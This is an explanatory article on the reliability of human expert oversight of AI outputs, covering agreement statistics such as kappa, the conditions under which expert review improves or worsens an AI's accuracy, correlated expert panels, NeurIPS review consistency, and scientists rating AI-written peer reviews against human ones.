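# The reliability of human expert oversight of AI reasoning systems

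## What expert oversight is and how its reliability is measured

Expert oversight of an AI system is the review of its output by a person qualified in the field, who can accept, change or reject it. For example, when a patient has a head CT scan in an emergency department, software highlights a suspect region and gives a probability of an acute bleed. A radiologist then examines the same images and decides whether to accept the result. If the software has mistaken a harmless calcification for blood, the radiologist can overrule it and spare the patient a needless intervention. But the radiologist can also overrule a correct alarm, leaving the patient without treatment.

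*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. This includes the engineer who watches for a slow decline in the software's performance and the compliance officer who orders retraining. Expert oversight of AI reasoning is the narrower task of judging individual outputs, such as diagnoses, proofs or grades.

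Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to a decision does not by itself improve the outcome. If an official accepts a system's output mainly because the system produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

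The reliability of expert review depends on three things: whether experts agree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts on the same item, whether those verdicts are correct, and whether the answer after review is better than the one the AI gave. Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. Three radiologists can agree that a scan is clear and all miss the bleed. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time can still make results worse by replacing all the readings of software that is right 98% of the time.

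To find out whether a verdict is right, a researcher needs ground truth, an answer confirmed by something other than the reviewers' opinion, such as a follow-up scan or a tissue sample. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also accept expert consensus as ground truth. Consensus is often the best source available, but when a panel's consensus defines the correct answer, the panel as a whole cannot be scored as wrong, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy.

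### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is percent agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, distinguish two ways to measure agreement. In an inter-observer study, different people judge the same items, while in an intra-observer study, one person judges the same items on separate occasions to measure how much their verdicts change between occasions.

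Percent agreement can be high when two reviewers share almost no view of which answers are bad. Suppose that each of them approves 90% of an AI system's answers and that each picks the 90% at random, without regard to the other. They both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree on 82% without having read a word. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out this chance agreement and compares the remainder with the most that the reviewers could have achieved beyond chance:

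kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If the two reviewers actually agree on 85% of the answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. Over 200 answers their verdicts would look like this:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| A rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
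| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Reviewer A rejects 20 answers, and reviewer B rejects only 5 of them. This low agreement matters because anyone who relies on review to catch errors cares mostly about the rejections.

The same 85% agreement can yield a respectable kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance alone would produce agreement on only 52%, and kappa is 0.69. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a veterinary example. Two examiners who decided whether dogs' eyes were sound enough for breeding agreed on 88% of left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When Kowalska and colleagues adjusted the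 numbers so that passes and failures were about equally common, but kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

Statisticians have proposed adjusted versions of kappa that do not depend on how common each verdict is. One doubles the observed agreement and subtracts 1, which would give reviewers A and B a fairly high 0.70. That seems a poor choice for overseeing a mostly accurate AI system, since it hides the low agreement on rejections shown in the table. Reporting agreement separately for each verdict, as both guides describe, is a more useful supplement. Reviewers A and B have 92% agreement on approvals and 25% on rejections.

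Kappa still needs careful interpretation. Researchers often label ranges of values with terms such as "slight" or "almost perfect", but Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. They also advise caution in comparing kappas from studies in which the verdicts are not equally common. Small samples make the estimate imprecise. In an example that Vanbelle and colleagues use, five obstetricians rate 20 recordings, and kappa is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67. When there are more than two reviewers, researchers must also choose whether to define agreement as unanimity, a majority, or the average over all pairs. The average is the usual choice, but it can conceal one reviewer who differs from the rest. Pairs of the five obstetricians agree on 73% of recordings on average, but this rises to 88% if the one who calls 60% of the recordings abnormal is excluded.

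Reviewers who see the AI's answer before giving their own verdicts may agree because each followed the AI. If two reviewers accept every answer, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

High agreement between reviewers does not show that they are accurate, because two reviewers with a kappa of 1 may share every mistake. Disagreement, however, implies a minimum error rate. When the verdict is yes or no, exactly one of two reviewers who disagree is wrong, so reviewers who disagree on 15% of answers must have an average error rate of at least 7.5%.

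### When review improves on the AI

Two rates describe how expert review changes the AI's answers. The repair rate, c, is the share of wrong AI answers that the expert changes to right ones. The spoiling rate, h, is the share of right AI answers that the expert changes to wrong ones. An expert can notice an error without repairing it, as when a physician rejects a wrong diagnosis but writes down a different wrong one. In a yes-or-no task, however, rejecting a wrong answer always repairs it.

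Studies use different terms for these outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls repair "corrective override" and spoiling "detrimental override". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance, which differ from repair and spoiling rates because they depend on what the person answered before seeing the AI's advice. Many reviewers see the AI's diagnosis as soon as they open the file and never form a first answer, but repair and spoiling rates still apply to them.

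Now let a be the AI's accuracy. A share a of its answers is right to begin with, and the expert leaves 1 − h of those intact. A share 1 − a is wrong, and the expert repairs c of those. So:

final accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a gives the change that the review makes, which is (1 − a)c − ah. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)c > ah

which is to say that the expert must repair more answers than the expert spoils. Campagner and colleagues arrive at an equivalent condition by another route. They list the eight possible combinations of right and wrong for the person's first opinion, the AI's answer and the final decision, and they prove that the final decision is more accurate than the AI only when one set of combinations outweighs another. Rearranged, their inequality sets all the cases in which a wrong AI answer ends up right against all the cases in which a right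 one ends up wrong.

The rule has an uncomfortable consequence for good AI systems. Suppose an expert repairs half of all wrong answers and spoils only 2% of right ones, so that c = 0.5 and h = 0.02. For every 1,000 answers, the review has these effects:

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 16 | 88.4% |
| 90% | 50 | 18 | 93.2% |
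| 95% | 25 | 19 | 95.6% |
| 99% | 5 | about 20 | 97.5% |

In every row, the expert corrects 50% of the AI's errors (c) and spoils 2% of its right answers (h). The review raises the accuracy of a 90% accurate AI by more than three points but lowers that of a 99% accurate AI by a point and a half. The break-even accuracy is a = c / (c + h), here about 96.2%. Above that, review does more harm than good, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Even an expert who corrected every error but still spoiled 2% of right answers would reduce a 99% accurate AI to about 98%. To avoid lowering that AI's accuracy, an expert who corrects half the errors could spoil no more than about one right answer in 200.

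In yes-or-no tasks, every override either corrects an AI error or introduces a new one, so review helps when more than half of the overrides are right. A hospital could check this version of the rule against its own records if it later learns the truth about the cases. Campagner and colleagues call a closely related condition Human Correction. The expert is right in 50 of 68 overrides (74%) with the 90% accurate AI, but in only about 5 of 25 (20%) with the 99% accurate AI. Doctors know the same effect from screening for rare diseases, where a decent test can still produce mostly false alarms.

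These measures count errors without weighing the harm each one does. A missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to a second look, so a hospital might sensibly accept slightly lower accuracy in return for fewer missed bleeds. The expert's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition that includes both the loss from an error and the cost of a review. Review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than that cost divided by that loss. If review were free, it would only need to improve accuracy.

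### Better than whom?

The same review can look like a success or a failure depending on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. Human augmentation means that the human and the AI together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that together they do better than either does alone.

If an expert working alone is right in 80% of cases, the AI in 90%, and the expert with the AI's help in 86%, the improvement over the expert alone is called augmentation. A hospital with these results could truthfully say that AI has made its doctors more accurate, even though the doctors with AI are four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. The same pattern appears in the experiments pooled in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), where human-AI combinations on average do better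 than people working alone but worse than whichever of the human or the AI does better alone.

The break-even rule compares the accuracy of the reviewed answer with that of the AI alone. Exceeding the AI's accuracy guarantees synergy when the AI is more accurate than the expert, but does not guarantee it when the expert is more accurate, because the expert might have done even better without seeing the AI's answer.

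Which standard fits depends on the available alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues allow that augmentation can be enough where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. But expert oversight is usually claimed to make the AI's output safer to rely on, and a comparison with the expert alone cannot support that claim. Gaube and colleagues place synergy at the top of a scale of effective oversight, above catching the system's errors and taking over when the system fails.

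### Why the rates move

The drop from 99% to 97.5% is calculated with c and h held constant as the AI improves, but they probably change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives two reasons to expect the repair rate to fall: human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to see. However, experts who have come to trust an accurate system will overrule it less, so they will spoil fewer right answers.

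Suppose that for the 99% accurate AI the repair rate falls to 0.2 and the spoiling rate to 0.002. In 1,000 answers, the expert then repairs two wrong answers and spoils about two right ones, so the review costs money but leaves accuracy at about 99%.

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of every answer raises both c and h, which may make the result better or worse. Getting better at telling which answers are wrong always improves the result. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that people develop this skill when they find out afterwards which answers were correct, feedback that most experiments leave out. Their evidence is correlational, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, it would be rash to apply a repair rate measured on one AI system to its successor, or one measured on reviewers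 who receive feedback to reviewers who never do.

One well-known cause of a low repair rate is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, overlooking a problem the system failed to flag and acting on its wrong advice. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show automation bias, because a careful reviewer of a 99% accurate system should accept nearly all of its outputs.

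Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having two AI systems debate before a human judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point to an older sense of the term, which is making good use of limited human oversight. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) sets out a "sandwiching" test, in which non-experts use a scalable oversight method to try to get reliable work from a model and experts then judge whether they succeeded. The test can therefore be no more trustworthy than the experts.

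## Two expert panels: one disagreed, the other agreed and was wrong

In a small 2026 study, three psychiatrists rated the same AI-written replies to people in distress and disagreed consistently about what makes a good reply. In another small study from that year, 15 specialists predicted which of two versions of a web page had won a real test. Although they mostly agreed with each other, their predictions were no more accurate than chance.

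### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, collected 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and compulsions. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating guide and practising on other replies. Each then rated every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it, on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. They scored each factor from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of every level.

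The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or noise. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. The values ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly a reply states the AI's limits and recommends professional help) to 0.295 for active listening. With all factors pooled, the value was 0.27.

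Much of the disagreement was systematic. Rater A gave an average score of 4.19 across all factors and rater C gave 3.64. The gap was far wider on boundaries, 3.82 against 2.13, because A found nearly all the replies acceptable and C found nearly all of them inadequate. C gave a 2 on boundaries to 332 of all 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. C would have given a 2 to about 157 of those 170 even if the two sets of scores were unrelated, so the raters were not ranking the replies in opposite orders.

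Interviews explained the gap. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional, which few replies did. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both clinical philosophies defensible and doubt that more training or discussion would reconcile them. The rating guide may also have contributed to the gap. Its description of level 4 combines a clear statement of the AI's role with a recommendation of professional care, so a reply with only the recommendation fits no level well. Scoring the two separately would probably have brought A and C closer to agreement on what each reply contained, but not on how much a missing disclaimer matters.

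C gave the highest scores of the three raters on both harm factors, so C was not simply the strictest. Jafari and colleagues interpret these scores as C seeing the most danger, but in their guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the guide, C rated the replies as safer than the other two raters did, but worse at stating their limits.

Averaging the scores hides all of this. If A gives 4 and C gives 2, the average is 3, which in the guide describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, and neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way. A reply that everyone scored 3 can also get the same average as one that split the panel. The average depends heavily on who is on the panel. The mean boundaries score is 3.16 with all three psychiatrists and 3.68 without C, so a developer facing a pass mark of 3.5 could turn a failure into a pass by leaving C out.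 But C has little effect on which replies rank highest, because C's 2s lower nearly every reply's average by a similar amount.

Averaging three raters raises the pooled intraclass correlation to 0.53, but this treats their differences as noise around a shared standard, and they had no shared standard on boundaries. The ratings were also furthest apart on some of the most dangerous subjects, though the difference was modest. They differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

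### Fifteen specialists, 50 web pages

One of the psychiatrists said there is no blood test for a good reply. Web pages have something like one in the A/B test, where a company shows each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and counts which version leads to more purchases or sign-ups. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) used such tests to measure how well an AI system could pick the winning versions from screenshots, and recruited human experts for comparison.

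The 15 experts had each run A/B tests for at least two years. They saw 50 tests with statistically significant results, half won by the original page and half by the new version. None of the experts had studied the collection that the tests came from. Predictions for tests that an expert recognised did not count, which left 740.

The experts were right 48.5% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 got 24 of the 50 tests right, and even their most confident predictions were right only 49.3% of the time. But the experts often agreed with each other, with a mean pairwise kappa of 0.53. If they chose each version about equally often, two experts picked the same one in roughly 77% of tests. A client who consulted three of them would often have heard the same answer three times, and could easily have taken the agreement as evidence that the answer was right.

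Dooskin attributes the pattern to folk wisdom, the profession's shared beliefs about which designs sell. A majority vote amplifies such beliefs. If 70% of practitioners would pick the losing version of a page, one chosen at random is wrong 70% of the time, but the majority vote of 15 chosen at random is wrong 95% of the time. Likewise, the majority is right 95% of the time when 70% would pick the winner. If the profession's beliefs favour the winner on only half of all pages, the majority will be right on about half of them, however many people vote.

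With only 50 tests, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 38% to 59%, so the experts may have had a little skill. Dooskin labels the result exploratory. Dooskin also works for Squoosh, which sells AI screening of web pages and benefits if human experts look weak. Still, the finding fits an earlier contest that Dooskin cites, in which more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 correct answers on eight tests and nobody reached the six needed for a prize.

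### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A standard formula converts a panel of judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose that each of n judges makes errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of their errors then has the variance

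[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The first term adds up the judges' own variances and the second adds up what each pair has in common. If m judges were fully independent, their average would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the web-page panel, n is 15 and r is 0.54, so m = 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

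| Judges on the panel | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 10 | 1.9 |

Hiring another 85 web-page experts would therefore raise the panel's effective number of independent judges by less than 0.1, because averaging cancels only the part of each judge's error that the others do not share.

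The r in the formula is the correlation between errors. Kohli warns against using kappa for it, because kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. The correlation between votes can also mislead, because judges who are always right always vote alike but share no errors. For this reason, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. Dooskin's 0.54 is a correlation between votes, but the distinction matters little there because the experts' votes had almost no relation to the truth.

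A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this with a simple model in which judges sometimes all copy one opinion and otherwise vote independently. If each of 15 judges is right 70% of the time and they copy in 54% of cases, the correlation is 0.54 and the effective number is 1.8, as for the web-page experts. The majority is right 70% of the time when the judges copy and 95% of the time when they vote independently. Overall, it is right 81.5% of the time, well above the 70% of a single judge. If each judge is right only 50% of the time, the majority is also right 50% of the time.

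Some panels of AI judges have outperformed their best member, and others have not. Kohli's nine language models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. On a similar test, the majority did clearly worse than the best model, 77.7% against 84.2%, and weighting the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 models provided only about two effective votes by the same measure. But the panel of 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), equivalent to about 2.6 votes, outperformed every one of its members. Errors in that panel had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge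 from a new family helped more than adding another from the same one. The human equivalent would be to recruit someone with different training or evidence.

The formula isn't useful for the psychiatrists. Using their 0.087 for boundaries as r would make them worth 2.6 independent judges out of three, an excellent score. But r measures errors, and there is no ground truth to show whether A's 4 or C's 2 is an error.

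### Whether experts repeat their own verdicts

Experts may disagree because each applies a different standard, or because each would give a different answer on another day. Each psychiatrist saw each reply only once, so their ratings cannot distinguish between these causes. Retesting the same experts can. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports such a retest. About seven months after an initial test, 72 fingerprint examiners each received 25 pairs of prints that they had already compared, without being told that they had seen them before. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger.

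The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and about 90% of their exclusions, which are verdicts that two prints come from different fingers. Most changed verdicts became "inconclusive". They repeated only about 70% of their verdicts on comparisons they had called difficult. Much of the disagreement between examiners was over the same prints on which individual examiners changed their own verdicts, which suggests that it came more from borderline evidence than from different standards.

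The examiners repeated their mistakes less often than their correct verdicts. Of 226 wrong exclusions, they repeated 68, or 30%, and Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time. A second examination would therefore have raised doubts about most of these errors, and more often if a different examiner did it than if the same one did it months later. But few of those doubts would have led to a correction, since the examiners correctly matched only 47 of the 226 pairs on the retest.

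These examiners had initially wrongly excluded about 9% of the matching pairs they compared, so 19% implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between their errors. This corresponds to the middle column of the table above, where adding a second or third judge helps considerably.

In medicine, how consistently experts repeat their own judgments varies with the diagnosis. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies about six months after their first diagnosis. They agreed with their first diagnosis on 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with atypia, meaning abnormal-looking cells.

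Bail decisions look more like the psychiatrists' ratings. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rulings by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Rulings on similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate made both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. This is weaker evidence than a retest because the cases were similar, not identical. The court data also lacked details that the magistrates knew, such as how severe an assault had been, so some of the apparent inconsistency may have been justified.

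### What carries over to other fields

Neither of the 2026 panels measured oversight. The psychiatrists scored replies but could not correct or reject them, and the web-page experts made their predictions without seeing an AI's answer. Neither study therefore gives a repair rate or a spoiling rate.

This panel of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, shows that qualified people can disagree this much even after a joint training session. Three people are far too few to show how often this happens, and another three might have agreed more. Similar disagreements have occurred elsewhere, for instance between separate committees that judged the same papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

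The web-page result probably applies least in fields where experts have enough evidence in front of them to settle the question. A complete mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, but a screenshot may not contain enough to predict what thousands of visitors will do. Forecasts and plans are closer to the web-page case, especially where experts seldom learn the outcome.

Even within one specialty, a single agreement figure can mislead. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists diagnose 792 suspicious skin lesions. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, where the panel was unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases. The researchers then used the panel's majority vote as ground truth, and the most experienced member decided cases that had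 no majority.

Mistakes that experts share are a particular problem for oversight because the AI may make them too. In Dooskin's experiments, AI judges with different models or instructions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, but with the real winners at only about 0.2. They also agreed more with winners the catalogue had declared on weak statistical evidence than with well-established ones. Dooskin suspects that the models had absorbed the same folk wisdom as the people who compiled the catalogue. If so, an expert who reviewed the AI's predictions would tend to approve the wrong ones.

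## Scientists judging human and AI peer reviews

In peer review, a few specialists read a submitted paper, list its faults and recommend accepting or rejecting it. AI systems now write such reviews too, and judging the quality of those reviews requires experts. Scientists have therefore been tested both as reviewers of papers and as judges of reviews written by others.

### Two committees judge the same papers

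In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers tested how much their decisions depend on who reads a paper by sending about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

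| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Acceptance rate for these papers | 25% | 22.7% |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions if both committees drew lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same if both committees drew lots | 75% | 77.3% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by much, with a kappa of 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. The 23.0% disagreement rate for 2021 is slightly low because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and each withdrawal counts as agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

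Many of the split papers were borderline. The 2021 disagreement falls to 16.0% if a rejection marked as open to promotion counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, and an acceptance marked as open to demotion counts as agreeing with a rejection. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous. They agreed least about the best papers. One committee chose 29 for talks and other special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

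Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to individual opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives paper i as

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where f is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, b is the reviewer's general leniency and e is that reviewer's particular view of that paper. The variance of f was 1.28 and that of e was 1.27, so once leniency is removed, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share.

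These results don't establish which committee was right, so Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later as a rough substitute for ground truth. Review scores had no detectable relation to citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05), but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones, which they had identified badly. That may be a little harsh, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect.

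Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it barely increased agreement between the two committees in 2021, whose average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) studied the same process at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, where the correlation between two reviews of the same submission rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during rebuttal and discussion in 2025. The paper also simulated the score changes without adding any new information about the submissions. Reviewers in the simulation agreed more, but the share of selected submissions that belonged in the top 32%, ranked by whatever notion of quality reviewers share, fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real rebuttals can correct mistakes, so the simulation shows only that converging scores do not prove that decisions are better. Similarly,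 committees of AI reviewers in *APRES* (2026) were more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, but this does not prove that they made better decisions.

It is unclear whether review has become less reliable as conferences have grown. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Arbuzov and colleagues find a decline in first-round scores. In their model, a rerun of ICLR 2027 with new reviewers would accept 47% of the originally accepted papers, compared with 32% under random selection.

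### Rating reviews one criticism at a time

Matching the human verdict is a weak test for an AI reviewer if another committee would have reversed half of the acceptances. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) looked at individual criticisms instead. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, along with the original human reviews. Three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files, the code and web search. Forty-five scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields.

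The scientists judged each criticism in up to three steps:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt made it "not correct", and the rating stopped there.
2. If it is correct, how significant is it? The options were significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) and not significant. A criticism in the lowest category went no further.
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

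A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, significant at the highest level and well supported. The scientists also picked each paper's best and worst human reviewers. The table gives averages across papers, with significance on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
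| Worst-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewers but did better overall because raters called 68% of its correct criticisms significant, compared with 53% for the humans.

Part of this lead may come from the length of the reviews. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and had instructions to put the most important first, while human reviewers listed as many as they liked, including typos. Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could just as well help the AI when the score is a percentage. In absolute numbers, the best humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. When the researchers later raised the cap to 15 for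 a newer model, GPT-5.4, it made twice as many criticisms of similar quality. This suggests that the cap was not the main cause, although an AI system did the rating in that test.

The scientists' overall impressions were also less favourable to the AI than the 60.0% result. They thought GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the best human review on 48.6% of papers, and preferred the best human review on the rest.

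### New criticisms, repeated criticisms and typical mistakes

About a quarter of the AI criticisms (26%) did not appear in any human review of the same paper. Of these new criticisms, 82% were correct and 48% were fully positive, only slightly lower than the rates for AI criticisms that humans had also made. An AI judge decided which criticisms matched, and the 95% confidence interval for the 26% is wide, from 16% to 35%.

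The AI reviewers repeated each other much more than the humans did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Of the pairs from two different AI models, 21% matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans.

The sevenfold gap overstates the difference, because shorter lists produce higher percentages. Two identical lists of five criticisms have 5 matches among 25 pairs, or 20%, while two identical lists of ten have 10 among 100, or 10%. The AI reviewers still repeated one another much more on a fairer measure, the share of criticisms that only one member of a panel raised, which was 24% for three AI reviewers and 45% for three humans.

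The scientists' comments describe 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was ignorance of a field's customs. GPT-5.2's review criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis, but an expert explained that the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it. The second most common was making excessive demands. The third was claiming that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5's review stated that an air-quality paper had not corrected a known bias, although the paper set out the correction over several lines, with an equation. Kim and colleagues sorted only the comments about AI reviews, so the tally cannot show how often human reviewers make the same mistakes.

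An AI reviewer's harshness may depend on its task. It can exaggerate faults when it has to list them but be too generous when it has to give a score. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to score research hypotheses. The models put nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, including weak ideas that scientists marked down severely.

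### How far to trust the raters

For 27 of the 82 papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two raters agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 84.7% of human criticisms and 87.6% of AI criticisms, but kappa was only 0.12 for the human criticisms, compared with 0.47 for the AI ones.

Kappa is low for the human criticisms because the raters called nearly all of them correct. If both raters were equally strict, the figures imply roughly the following for every 100 criticisms:

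| | Both say correct | Raters split | Both say incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human criticisms | 83 | 15 | 2 |
| AI criticisms | 80 | 12 | 7 |

When one scientist called a human reviewer's criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about one time in five, compared with just over half the time for AI criticisms. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to confirm, since anyone can check, for example, whether a paper contains an equation.

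This disagreement affects the ranking less than one might expect from the 0.12. The same scientist rated all the reviews of a given paper, so a strict rater was strict with every reviewer, and random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. Errors that both raters confirmed were more common among AI criticisms, which gives some support to the finding that AI reviewers make more mistakes than good human reviewers.

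Bias is a bigger worry, because the survey sheets showed which reviews were by AI, and the AI criticisms had a distinctive format of a claim followed by quotations. Scientists could have marked them down out of distrust of AI, or up because the neat quotations impressed them. The raters also had no training session. GPT-5.2's lead comes mainly from its significance ratings, on which two raters chose the same level only 59.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.31).

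GPT-5.2's 24-point lead over the worst-rated human is probably too large for these problems to explain fully. Its lead of about 12 points over the best-rated human, with a confidence interval from 3 to 20, might disappear in a blind comparison.

### Planting errors in papers

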